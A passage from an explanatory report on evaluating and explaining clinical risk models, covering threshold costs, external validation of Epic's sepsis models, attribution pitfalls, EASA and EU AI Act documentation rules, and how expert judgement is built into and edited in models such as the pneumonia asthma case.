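The designer must also think to divide the patients by asthma. Audits often group patients by age, sex and ethnicity, and the asthma error could easily go unnoticed in all of those groups.

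### The cost of mistakes at the threshold

Neither the AUROC nor the calibration error takes into account how much harm each kind of mistake does. For that, the designer needs two rates at the chosen threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it leaves alone. The expected cost per patient is then

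π × (1 − sensitivity) × C_miss + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) × C_false

where π is the share of patients who have the outcome, C_miss is the cost of missing one of them, and C_false is the cost of a needless call. For a patient with risk *p*, a call is worthwhile if *p* × C_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_false. The two sides are equal at a risk of

C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The hospital's threshold of 20% is therefore right if a missed deterioration costs four times as much as a needless call. (This assumes that a call always prevents the harm.)

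None of the 1,000 patients reached the threshold, so the tool missed all 150 deteriorations. If a needless call counts as a loss of one unit and a missed deterioration as four, the total loss was 600 units. Calling the intensive care team for all 100 patients with asthma would have avoided 30 missed deteriorations (120 units) and added 70 needless calls (70 units). Calling the team for all the other 900 patients would have raised the loss for that group from 480 units to 780. The threshold works for patients without asthma but not for patients with asthma, because their risk estimates are too low.

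Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital record software, offers a deterioration index. In one study that Patel and colleagues reviewed, a threshold of 54 caught 24% of deteriorations, and 14% of the flags were correct. A threshold of 41 caught 50%, but only 6% of the flags were correct. The AUROC was 0.80 at either threshold because it summarises performance across all thresholds. The published rates imply that a little over 1% of the cases were deteriorations. At that rate, the lower threshold is better only if a missed deterioration is more than about 20 times as harmful as a false alarm.

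The AUROC can't answer that question, so *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), calls for sensitivity and the share of alerts that are correct at thresholds relevant to clinical practice.

### A sepsis model that did worse in independent tests

Designers usually test a model first on held-out data from the same source as the training data. External validation tests the model on cases from other places, and prospective validation checks predictions the model makes in real time, before anyone knows the outcome.

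Epic released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred (67%).

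About one in eight alerts was correct (843 of 6,971). Even a correct alert is of little use if the doctor has already started treatment. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts.

A co-author, Karandeep Singh, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The model was therefore trained to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The first version also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who prescribed them for suspected sepsis could raise the score.

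Singh added that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis and wasn't wrong. The fall to 0.63 therefore reflects a stricter test as well as a new hospital. The stricter test was more relevant to the clinicians who received the alerts because they needed a warning before they had recognised the sepsis themselves.

Michigan's result was not unusual. When Patel and colleagues combined three studies covering 11 sites or hospital groups, the model's AUROC averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. However, external validation does not always show poor performance. The deterioration index had an average AUROC of 0.79 in outside studies, close to the 0.80 from Epic's own sites.

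### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in real time on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each system, they set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

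| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold score | Alerted patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 in the same study, so the new one is clearly better. Part of the apparent jump from 0.63 arose because the hospitals and the definition of sepsis also changed.

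MetroHealth had the best discrimination, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because fewer of its patients had sepsis. The thresholds also aren't interchangeable. If Michigan used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

The choice of which cases to count also affects the result. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour if the patient hasn't had a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If we count those patients as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%.

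Another choice is whether to evaluate the model by patient or by prediction. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, many researchers evaluate such models by patient. When Wong, Currey and colleagues instead checked whether sepsis followed each score within four hours, the AUROC was only 0.75 to 0.86, and sepsis followed just 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold. A nurse who has to respond to each alert will find this percentage more informative than the share of alerted patients who develop sepsis during their stay.

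The researchers also compared performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but they found no major differences to suggest that any of these characteristics had a separate effect.

Many models never undergo tests like these. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 169 studies of AI models for kidney disease. Only 12 assessed calibration, 17 tested the model in another region or institution, and four used an independent outside dataset. In 122 of the studies, the model detected disease that was already present, which papers in this field often call prediction. A high AUROC on that task is weak evidence that a model can predict future disease.

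### Changes after release

A model can also become less accurate after a successful validation. Suppose the hospital moves the tool to the respiratory ward, where 80% of patients have asthma and so belong to the group whose risks it underestimates. The same formula would then underestimate the average risk by a wide margin.

A model's advice can also change the outcomes that designers measure when they monitor it in use. If a doctor responds to an alert and prevents a patient from deteriorating, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. Retraining the model on those records could lead it to underestimate the risk for similar patients. A doctor's response can also make an alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, which an alert might prompt a doctor to place. They found no significant change in sepsis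 rates after the new model's introduction, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

### Describing the whole model

Evaluation can show that the tool underestimates the risk of patients with asthma, but the designer still has to find out why. Additive models make this easiest. Their general form is

log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where each input has its own function f that nothing else affects. The designer can plot each function as a curve and read off what the model does at every value. The hospital tool is the simplest kind of additive model, with a single weight for each input, and anyone who reads the list will find −1.0 next to asthma.

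The curves describe the model accurately but can mislead people about the patients. When two inputs nearly always occur together, training can't reliably determine how much of their joint effect belongs to each. One curve may then be too steep and the other too flat, even though the predictions are good.

The asthma weight alone doesn't prove that the risk estimates are wrong, since early treatment might keep these patients safer. The observed rate of 30% rules this out for the 100 patients above. A designer can use the weight to decide which group to examine, then check the outcomes in that group to see whether the weight does harm.

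### Averages that hide important effects

For models too complicated to read directly, designers often combine the attributions from many cases. They can't simply average them, because when the baseline is the average patient, each input's attributions always average to zero. In the hospital tool, for example, the 10% of patients with asthma have an attribution of −0.90 for that input, and the other 90% have +0.10.

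The usual solution is to ignore the signs and average the sizes.

| Input | Weight | Average size of attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fast breathing | +1.2 | 0.50 |
| Age over 75 | +0.7 | 0.34 |
| Raised lactate | +0.9 | 0.29 |
| Asthma | −1.0 | 0.18 |

Asthma ranks last because few patients have it, although it has the second-largest weight and had the largest attribution for the first hospital patient. A designer who reviewed only the three most important inputs would miss asthma, the faulty input.

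A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes when the designer gives every case the same value for one input. For input j and value v, it plots

PD_j(v) = (1/N) × Σ f(v, the other inputs of case i)

where f is the model and the sum runs over all N cases. Suppose the designer adds oxygen therapy as a fifth input. In the new model, it lowers the predicted risk by 2 points for the 80% of patients with normal lactate and raises it by 8 points for the 20% with raised lactate. The average effect is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 8 = 0, so the plot is a flat line and the model appears to ignore oxygen therapy. Drawing a separate line for each patient would show the two opposite effects. Like marginal attributions, partial dependence also uses combinations of inputs that may never occur in real patients.

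A designer can also train a simple surrogate to imitate the model on all cases, not just those near one patient. For the hospital tool, a good surrogate is the rule "call if the patient has fast breathing and either raised lactate or an age over 75". If the four inputs are independent, this rule gives the same recommendation as the tool for 98.7% of patients.

The rule doesn't include asthma. It differs from the tool for 1.3% of patients, all of whom have asthma, including the patient with a predicted risk of 13%. The tool recommends no call for each of them. A surrogate with a high rate of agreement can therefore still fail to reproduce the model's faults, especially if the faults affect a small group.

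Koriche and Bounia describe a whole model by a small set of inputs that largely determines its output. They draw a random case, then a second one that matches it on those inputs, and measure how often the model gives both the same label. For the hospital tool, the best set of three inputs is fast breathing, lactate and age, and asthma is again the input left out. Two cases that match on those three inputs get the same recommendation almost 98% of the time.

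Finding the best set of inputs is harder in a larger model. One common shortcut adds the most useful input at each step, but it can leave out inputs that matter only in combination. On neural networks, Koriche and Bounia's method found the best set more often than this shortcut, especially for larger sets.

### What EASA expects of developers

Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 of EASA's concept paper set out what a company seeking approval should do for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators.

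| Objective | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List everyone other than end users who needs explanations, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise |
| EXP-02 | Define what kind of explanation each of them needs |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods for explaining the model, its outputs, or both |
| EXP-04 | Design the system to indicate how confident it is in an output |
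| EXP-05 | Monitor whether the inputs stay within the operating domain |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether the outputs stay within the expected limits of performance |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays within the specified level |
| EXP-08 | Include the results of this monitoring in the recorded data |
| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, and provide a way to retrieve them |

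Under EXP-02, explanations should at least help developers strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias and confirm that the model has no unintended behaviour. The asthma weight would be relevant to all three aims.

In EXP-03, EASA distinguishes explanations of the model itself from explanations of a single output. It expects explanations of the model to serve mainly the people involved in development and later investigation. Explanations of an output can be useful to everyone, including end users, and simple enough for people without machine learning expertise. For networks that analyse images, EASA's examples of model-level methods include finding the inputs that most strongly activate part of the network. Its examples for single outputs include saliency maps, which highlight the important parts of an image. EASA calls these methods illustrative and expects research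 to produce better ones.

EXP-04 to EXP-08 would count here as evaluation rather than explanation, since they concern how much people should rely on an output. EASA also puts evidence of performance first. It considers explainability "impractical" without learning assurance, its term for the process of gaining confidence that a trained model performs as intended.

EXP-05 covers the distribution of the inputs as well as their range. If the hospital moved the tool to the respiratory ward, every patient would pass a range check, because asthma is a permitted input. A distribution check would detect that the share of patients with asthma had risen from 10% to 80%. But neither check would flag the single patient with asthma on an ordinary ward.

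### Records for investigators

EXP-09 covers three uses of recorded data. An airline or other user organisation needs data to monitor the safety of its operations. The company that designed the system needs data to detect problems such as a gradual change in the inputs. Official investigators need data to reconstruct what happened before an accident. Their aim is to prevent another one, not to establish who was responsible.

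Recording should start automatically no later than the system does and continue as long as it operates. Investigators should be able to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and identify when cooperation between the system and its user broke down. This may require voice recordings, or images of what the user did at the workstation. Airborne systems also need storage that survives a crash and keeps the data without power.

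A hospital could apply the same principle. Suppose the second patient deteriorates overnight, after a nurse entered a lactate of 4.2 as 1.2. An investigator who has only the corrected record would calculate a risk of 29% and might conclude that the doctor ignored a recommendation to call. From the log, the investigator would learn that the tool had received 1.2 and displayed 14%. An attribution generated from the corrected record would explain the 29% risk, which the doctor never saw.

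### What Annex IV requires designers to document

The EU AI Act also requires much of this information in writing. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, providers must prepare technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on the market and keep it up to date. They write it for the authorities and the bodies that check compliance, rather than for operators. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

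The minimum contents appear on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page. Those most relevant to evaluation and explanation are:

- the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises, and the relevance of its parameters
- where relevant, the origin and selection of the training data, and how people labelled and cleaned them
- the technical measures that help users interpret outputs
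- the validation and testing procedures, with signed and dated test reports
- the overall expected accuracy and the accuracy for particular groups
- why the performance measures are appropriate for this system
- changes over the system's lifetime, and a plan for monitoring its performance after release.

The annex leaves many technical choices to the designer. It doesn't mention calibration, so a company could report a high AUROC without reporting whether events predicted at 15% risk happen about 15% of the time. For the hospital tool, an authority could object to this omission under the requirement to justify the performance measures, because doctors use the tool's percentages to make decisions. The annex also requires the "relevance of the different parameters", which could mean a list of weights, average attributions or a paragraph of text. An average attribution of 0.18 for asthma would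 arguably satisfy this requirement without revealing the problem.

The requirement for accuracy by group is more likely to reveal it, but only if the company treats patients with asthma as a group. The annex doesn't specify which groups to test.

### How engineers use explanations

Bhatt and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. They found that in most deployments, machine learning engineers used explanations to debug the model, and the people affected by its decisions did not see them. Engineers have more time than a doctor on a ward and can change the model if they find a fault, but they may still misread the explanations.

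For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197. The participants used tools that display either the curves of an additive model or SHAP attributions. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. Some took the existence of a clear chart as a sign that the model was ready to use. Designers evidently need training to read additive models well, even though these models may be readable in principle.

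Even a designer who reads the charts correctly may not know what to look for. Ribeiro and colleagues could recognise "Posting" as a bad reason for classifying a message because the word was visible and plainly irrelevant to religion. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case where the user doesn't know which misleading signal the model has learned. They planted signals in training images, confirmed that the models relied on them, and then tested three kinds of explanation, including attributions.

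The explanations were ineffective at revealing signals that users didn't already know about, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a planted signal when it didn't. A designer who trusted these explanations could overlook a real fault or spend time trying to fix one that doesn't exist.

External validation can help here because nobody has to guess which signal the model is using. If a model recognises pneumonia by a mark that one hospital's X-ray machine leaves on its images, its performance will probably fall at a hospital with a different machine. The designer would then know there was a problem, but would still have to find the cause. If both hospitals use the same kind of machine, the test may miss the problem.

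Work from 2026 shows that researchers still often produce explanations without this kind of test. Stan and colleagues describe a study of 1,062 patients at one hospital that used SHAP to explain predictions of a bowel complication after bladder surgery, both for individual patients and for the whole model. Nobody had tested the model at other hospitals, so the explanations couldn't show whether its predictions would hold there. Another study in their collection used synthetic patient data to show that an interpretable model may still treat groups unequally.

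Suleiman and colleagues found that 16 of the 169 kidney disease studies reported an explanation method. They caution that using SHAP or LIME doesn't by itself show that an explanation is stable, clinically meaningful or useful for a decision. Designers still need data from patients with known outcomes to check whether the explained predictions are correct.

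## How expert knowledge is built into a model and how it can be made visible

A designer who has checked the outcomes of past patients knows that the hospital tool underestimates the risk of patients with asthma. Before changing the weight for asthma, the designer will probably ask a lung specialist why asthma seemed to lower the risk and what the weight should be. If the answer changes the model, it becomes embedded expert knowledge, meaning domain experts' judgement that shapes the model's outputs. All models contain some, even those that developers describe as learned from data, because somebody chose which data to use and what to predict.

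### Where experts' judgement enters

Experts could influence the hospital tool in at least eight ways.

| Where judgement enters | Example from the hospital tool |
|---|---|
| Choice of inputs | A consultant picks lactate and leaves out blood pressure |
| Labels | Doctors decide which past events count as deterioration |
| Hand-written rules | The tool recommends a call after any seizure, whatever the score |
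| Causal or network structure | An expert draws a diagram in which a lack of oxygen raises both lactate and the risk |
| Prior probabilities | Before seeing any records, a doctor estimates that 5% of patients with none of the four inputs will deteriorate |
| Constraints on direction | Asthma may not lower the risk |
| Thresholds and costs | A missed deterioration counts as much as four needless calls |
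| Guidelines for a language model | The language model that words the recommendation receives the hospital's sepsis protocol |

Choosing a model's inputs can take a lot of judgement. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts which patients will have to return to intensive care within three days of leaving it. The researchers began with 6,496 items from a German hospital's records, excluded unsuitable ones such as billing information, and reviewed the remaining 1,362 with a senior physician, which left 169 variables.

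Experts sometimes deliberately set the labels a model learns from. In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians reviewed 4,608 episodes of unstable circulation or breathing in intensive care patients. Clinical judgement can also get into the labels unintentionally. In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025), the model predicted whether a child could come off a ventilator without needing it again within 48 hours. The records couldn't show what would have happened if doctors had tried earlier, so the researchers counted cases without an attempt as unsuccessful. They acknowledge that their model therefore mainly predicts when clinicians choose to try taking a child off the ventilator.

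Hand-written rules can override a learned model. In *AIM* (2026), a system that predicts health risks, clinical rules move some patients from moderate to high risk, for example if their LDL cholesterol stays high and their fasting glucose is getting worse. Expert knowledge can also take the form of a network. Stan and colleagues describe a system that reasons with a graph of facts about the cornea, which its developers have tried on 20 eyes. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (Chari, 2024) uses language models to find passages in diabetes guidelines that put a patient's predicted risk of kidney disease in context.

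A case breakdown reveals very little of the expert knowledge built into a model. For example, an attribution of +0.72 for raised lactate doesn't show who picked lactate, which events counted as deterioration, or who decided that a miss is four times as bad as a needless call.

### From MYCIN's rules to XPLAIN's reasons

Early expert systems consisted almost entirely of experts' judgement. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections such as meningitis. It contained several hundred rules from specialists, each with a number for how strongly the findings supported the conclusion. Under one rule, if a patient had a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile site, and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, there was evidence of strength 0.7 that the bacteria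 were *Bacteroides*.

A doctor could ask MYCIN why it requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and the program printed the rules it was using. These explanations accurately reflected the program's reasoning and showed exactly what knowledge the specialists had put in.

When William Clancey used MYCIN's rules in a program for teaching medical students, he found that they left out much of the reasoning behind them. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) discusses a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently stain the teeth, but the rule mentioned only the child's age and the drug. Students need to know the reason to tell when to break the rule, for example if the infection is life-threatening and no other drug will work.

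Clancey also found conditions in MYCIN's rules that had nothing to do with medicine. A rule about alcoholism first checked that the patient was an adult, so that the program wouldn't ask whether a small child drank too much. This check looked just like the medical conditions around it. The specialists knew the purpose of every condition but didn't need to write it down, because MYCIN ran equally well without the explanation.

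William Swartout's *XPLAIN* (1983) kept the reasons behind a program's advice so that it could explain them. It rebuilt part of a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The original program lowered the dose for patients with high blood calcium and could report this but not explain why. Swartout stored medical facts and general principles of treatment separately, then had software combine them into the working program and record every step. XPLAIN could then explain that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm, so a patient with high calcium should get less of the drug.

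This worked because people had written down the medical knowledge before the program existed. Nobody writes down a reason for a weight that a model learns from data. An expert can suggest a reason afterwards, but it may be a guess.

### Asthma in the pneumonia data

The best-known case of experts correcting a learned model began in the mid-1990s, when a large project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one dataset, neural networks reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on patients.

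*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that learned readable rules from patient data, including the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the prediction to send these patients home, they would have lost the care that kept them safe.

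The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma effect from a neural network, such as retraining it without that input, but they were more worried about what else it had learned. It might, for example, have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they also received intensive treatment. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could change the weight for asthma from negative to zero or positive.

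Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model, with a few added pairs of inputs, to the records of 14,199 of these patients, 10.9% of whom had died. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so a readable model no longer meant a large loss of accuracy. The model again showed the asthma pattern, and it also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk by Caruana, adds that the rules from the 1990s hadn't covered chest pain or heart disease, so nobody had noticed those patterns or been able to correct them.

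Experts' knowledge can also make a model worse. In the original study, specialists had divided each continuous measurement into clinically meaningful bands, including ten for age. When Caruana and colleagues used these bands in their additive model, its AUROC fell by about 0.01 because the model could no longer capture how risk varied within a band.

Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on the decision the model supports. In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the unedited model good for health insurers but said it needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to forecast deaths under the care patients usually get, but a forecast that assumes this care is misleading for a doctor who is deciding whether to give it.

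### Weighing an expert against the data

Suppose the hospital tool's asthma weight of −1.0 has a standard error of 0.3. The lung specialist's best guess is +0.3, and she is about 95% sure that the true value lies between −0.3 and +0.9, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.3. If both uncertainties follow a normal distribution, the combined estimate is

*w* = (ŵ / s² + m / τ²) / (1 / s² + 1 / τ²)

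where ŵ is the estimate from the data, s is its standard error, m is the specialist's guess and τ is her standard deviation. Statisticians call her guess and its uncertainty a prior. Here s and τ are equal, so her opinion counts as much as the whole dataset, and the combined weight is the midpoint, −0.35.

A constraint is a stricter way to use her judgement. The designer fits the model as usual, but only allows solutions in which asthma doesn't lower the risk:

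maximise ℓ(w) subject to w_asthma ≥ 0

where ℓ(w) is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the weights fit the data. If the other weights stay fixed, the asthma weight becomes the larger of ŵ and zero, so −1.0 moves to 0. The first hospital patient's risk then rises to 29%, as it would if he didn't have asthma.

| How the designer uses the specialist's judgement | Asthma weight | Patient's risk | Recommendation |
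|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −1.00 | 13% | No call |
| Prior with a standard deviation of 0.3 | −0.35 | 22% | Call |
| Prior with a standard deviation of 0.6 | −0.74 | 16% | No call |
| Prior with a standard deviation of 0.3, and ten times as many patients in the data | −0.88 | 14% | No call |
| Constraint that the weight is at least zero | 0 | 29% | Call |

The recommendation depends on how certain the specialist claims to be. The fourth row shows a risk of using priors. If all the records come from hospitals that treat patients with asthma early, ten times as many records will only make the model more confident in the wrong weight, even though more data usually improves an estimate. The formula treats the gap between the specialist's judgment and the data as chance error, but the cause is a difference in treatment. A constraint avoids this problem because adding data cannot override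 it.

Refitting the other weights under the constraint would lower the constant slightly to match the overall rate of deterioration in the training records, and the patient's risk would be about 27% instead of 29%. If wheezing were also an input, part of the asthma effect could shift to the wheezing weight, which is not constrained.

In this example, the hospital's own outcomes support the specialist. Setting the weight to zero raises the average prediction for the 100 patients with asthma from 12% to about 27%, close to the 30% who deteriorated.

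The doctor on the ward would see none of this history. Measured against the new hospital average of −2.18, the attribution for asthma is 0 and the other three attributions are unchanged. This correctly describes the finished model, but the attribution for asthma would also be 0 if the data had shown no link between asthma and deterioration. In fact, the data showed a strong link, and an expert overruled it.

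### What a clear account should contain

Stan and colleagues call for designers to document the sources of a model's knowledge as well as its data. A clear account should answer six questions. The answers here describe the asthma constraint, with invented details.

| Question | Answer for the asthma constraint |
|---|---|
| Whose judgement is it? | Two lung specialists at the hospital |
| What evidence is it based on? | Early transfer of patients with asthma in the training records; 30 deteriorations among 100 such patients here, where the tool predicted 12 |
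| Where does it apply? | Adults on ordinary wards, when deciding whether to call the intensive care team |
| How strongly does it weigh against the data? | Completely: no data can make the weight negative |
| How did the experts settle disagreements? | One wanted a weight of +0.3 and the other zero; they chose zero until more outcomes are available |
| What changes without it? | The weight returns to −1.0, and about 13 in 1,000 patients lose a recommendation to call, including the first hospital patient |

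The first two answers provide what Clancey found missing from MYCIN. A hospital that doesn't transfer patients with asthma early can see from the second answer why the original weight is wrong there. An insurer would learn from the third answer not to copy the constraint.

The designer can answer only the last question by running the model with and without the expert's contribution. This comparison is easy for a constraint or a threshold but much harder for labels, because without the doctors' decisions about what counts as deterioration, the model would have no outcome to predict.

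### Clinicians who edit a model

Correcting a model used to require someone who could write code. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduces GAM Changer, a program that displays each curve of an additive model and lets the user redraw it. Two physicians on the team edited two models with the researchers.

The first model used the records of 26,564 children to predict who should receive treatment for sepsis. Its predicted risk had a peak at a body temperature of about 96°F (35.6°C). There is no physiological reason why a child at 96°F should be in more danger than one at 95°F, so the team smoothed the peak away. The predicted risk also fell again when blood pressure was far below normal, so they raised that part of the curve. They expected this to cause some false alarms, since many extremely low readings are measurement errors, but the physician considered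 false alarms safer than missed cases. The edits therefore reflect a judgement about values as well as about physiology. In screening for prostate cancer, where false alarms do more harm, Wang, Kale and colleagues might edit in the other direction.

The second model used the same pneumonia data as Caruana and colleagues' study. The team removed the effect of asthma, so the model now treats these patients as average risk. They call this edit conservative because the model may need to rate patients with asthma above average risk. The model had also rated patients over 100 about as safe as people 30 years younger, so the team raised their predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients. This change affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the program's sample, a disproportionate number of them women, and caused the model to misclassify two more survivors as likely to die.

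The program shows such effects immediately, but they don't show whether an edit is right. The sample came from the training data, in which patients with asthma had received early intensive care, so correcting the asthma weight should make the model fit those records worse. A designer who accepts only edits that raise accuracy on old data will reject the correction that protects these patients.

GAM Changer saves every edit to a model with the time and a message where the user can explain it. Seven data scientists tried it on a model of loan repayment, and one said this history would help with documentation for auditors. The same person worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

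Hegselmann and colleagues measured how long an inspection takes. Two senior physicians and the model's developer checked 85 curves and charts in four hours, about three minutes each, and removed 18. They had agreed beforehand to look for four possible problems: unfair treatment of some groups, artefacts of data collection, contradictions of medical knowledge, and effects that they couldn't interpret. In the clearest success, the team noticed that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure for a blood-clotting test in 2019, so what the model had learned from older results no longer applied.

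The clinicians made ten of the 18 removals because nobody could interpret the effect, which is a weaker reason than knowing that the effect is wrong.

Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that the inspection also made the model generalise better, since its AUROC on held-back data rose from 0.646 to 0.680. However, the model had scored 0.681 before they added five charts that each combined two inputs. They later removed all five, which alone could explain the improvement. Removing the other 13 curves made little difference to the AUROC.

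### Combining clinicians' ratings with learned rules

Digitale and colleagues let 25 clinicians influence their ventilator model without editing it directly. The model consisted of 46 rules learned from one children's intensive care unit, each describing a group of patients. The clinicians rated how likely each group was to come off the ventilator successfully compared with all patients, which took most of them about 20 minutes. The researchers ranked the rules once by the clinicians' ratings and once by the actual success rates, then calculated

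disagreement = (rank in the data − rank by clinicians) / SD

where SD is the standard deviation of the ratings. A gap counts for more when the clinicians agree with each other. The largest disagreement was over a group that ranked 1st in the data, meaning the lowest chance of success, and 43rd by the clinicians. With an SD of 0.65, the result is about −65.

Dropping the three most disputed rules hardly changed the AUROC on later patients from the same unit (0.817 before, 0.814 after). At a second unit, it rose from 0.791 to 0.799, an improvement the researchers consider too small to matter clinically. Of the seven versions of the method they tried, three did significantly better than the original at the second unit. Both units belong to the same academic medical centre. Still, the pattern makes sense: rules that reflect one hospital's habits will predict well there, so the benefit of expert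 input can only appear elsewhere. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* reports the same pattern in an earlier study, where clinicians' ratings exposed hidden confounders (outside factors that create misleading links) and helped only on a different sample.

It is hard to say who was right about the most disputed group, which mainly contained children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours. In the training data, none of the children in this group came off the ventilator successfully. Among later patients, 20% did at the same unit and 40% did at the second unit, so the clinicians' optimism was at least partly justified. Digitale and colleagues still suspect that the clinicians misread the question and assumed that a doctor already considered these children ready to come off.

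Wang, Gu and colleagues also had clinicians review learned rules for their warning system. Software extracted 3,198 rules from the original model and cut them to 389. After the clinicians' review and retraining, 180 remained. The F1 score, which combines the share of events caught with the share of alerts that are correct, rose from 0.48 to 0.52 after the automatic cut and to 0.56 after the review. On data from US patients, the final system scored 0.53 and the original model at most 0.48. That difference also reflects the automatic cut and the retraining, so it doesn't show how much the clinicians contributed.

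### Wrong, outdated and contested expertise

A designer can estimate the expected loss from trusting an expert who is wrong. Suppose the first hospital patient's true risk is 13%, as the original tool predicted, but the specialist's constraint raises the estimate to 29% and leads to a call. If a needless call counts as a loss of 1 and a missed patient as a loss of 4, the expected loss is 0.87 from calling and 0.13 × 4 = 0.52 from not calling, so the error adds 0.35. If the specialist is right and the true risk is 29%, ignoring her adds 0.45. The designer should therefore accept the constraint if the specialist is at least 44% likely to be right. This threshold would be higher if needless calls were given more weight.

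Expert consensus can also turn out to be wrong. Until the 1990s, doctors generally avoided giving beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, to patients with heart failure. Randomised trials then showed that several of these drugs reduce deaths. A designer in the 1980s might have followed the consensus and required that beta blockers never lower a heart failure patient's predicted risk. Constraints override accurate data as well as misleading data, so the model could not have learned the drugs' benefit from any later data. If the designer had used a prior instead, new data would gradually have outweighed it.

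Designers can reduce this danger by continuing to estimate the weight without the constraint. At the hospital, they could do this with new patients from wards that don't transfer people with asthma early. If the weight is still clearly negative, the specialist's explanation doesn't hold and she should look again.

Averaging can conceal disagreement among experts. If two specialists propose weights of +0.6 and −0.6 for asthma, the average is zero, the same as if both had proposed zero. Digitale and colleagues handle this by giving disputed ratings less influence, but they caution that the method gives the most influence to experts who share the same bias.

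Some disagreements between experts are about what a model should do rather than about facts. In the loan model that the seven data scientists edited, people with almost no debt had a lower predicted chance of repaying than people with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debt often have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five still raised the scores for this group, one arguing that other inputs already covered experience and the other not wanting to punish people for having no debt. Of the other three, one left the scores unchanged and another would have asked finance experts first. More data on repayments wouldn't settle whether lenders should penalise people without debt.

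### Experts who approve what they already believe

An expert's approval is weak evidence if the expert would have approved almost anything plausible. Hegselmann and colleagues noticed that their team invented explanations for curves without clear evidence. The team also tended to trust the model more when a curve was hard to interpret, because it assumed the algorithm had found something useful. The researchers expect another team would have removed different curves.

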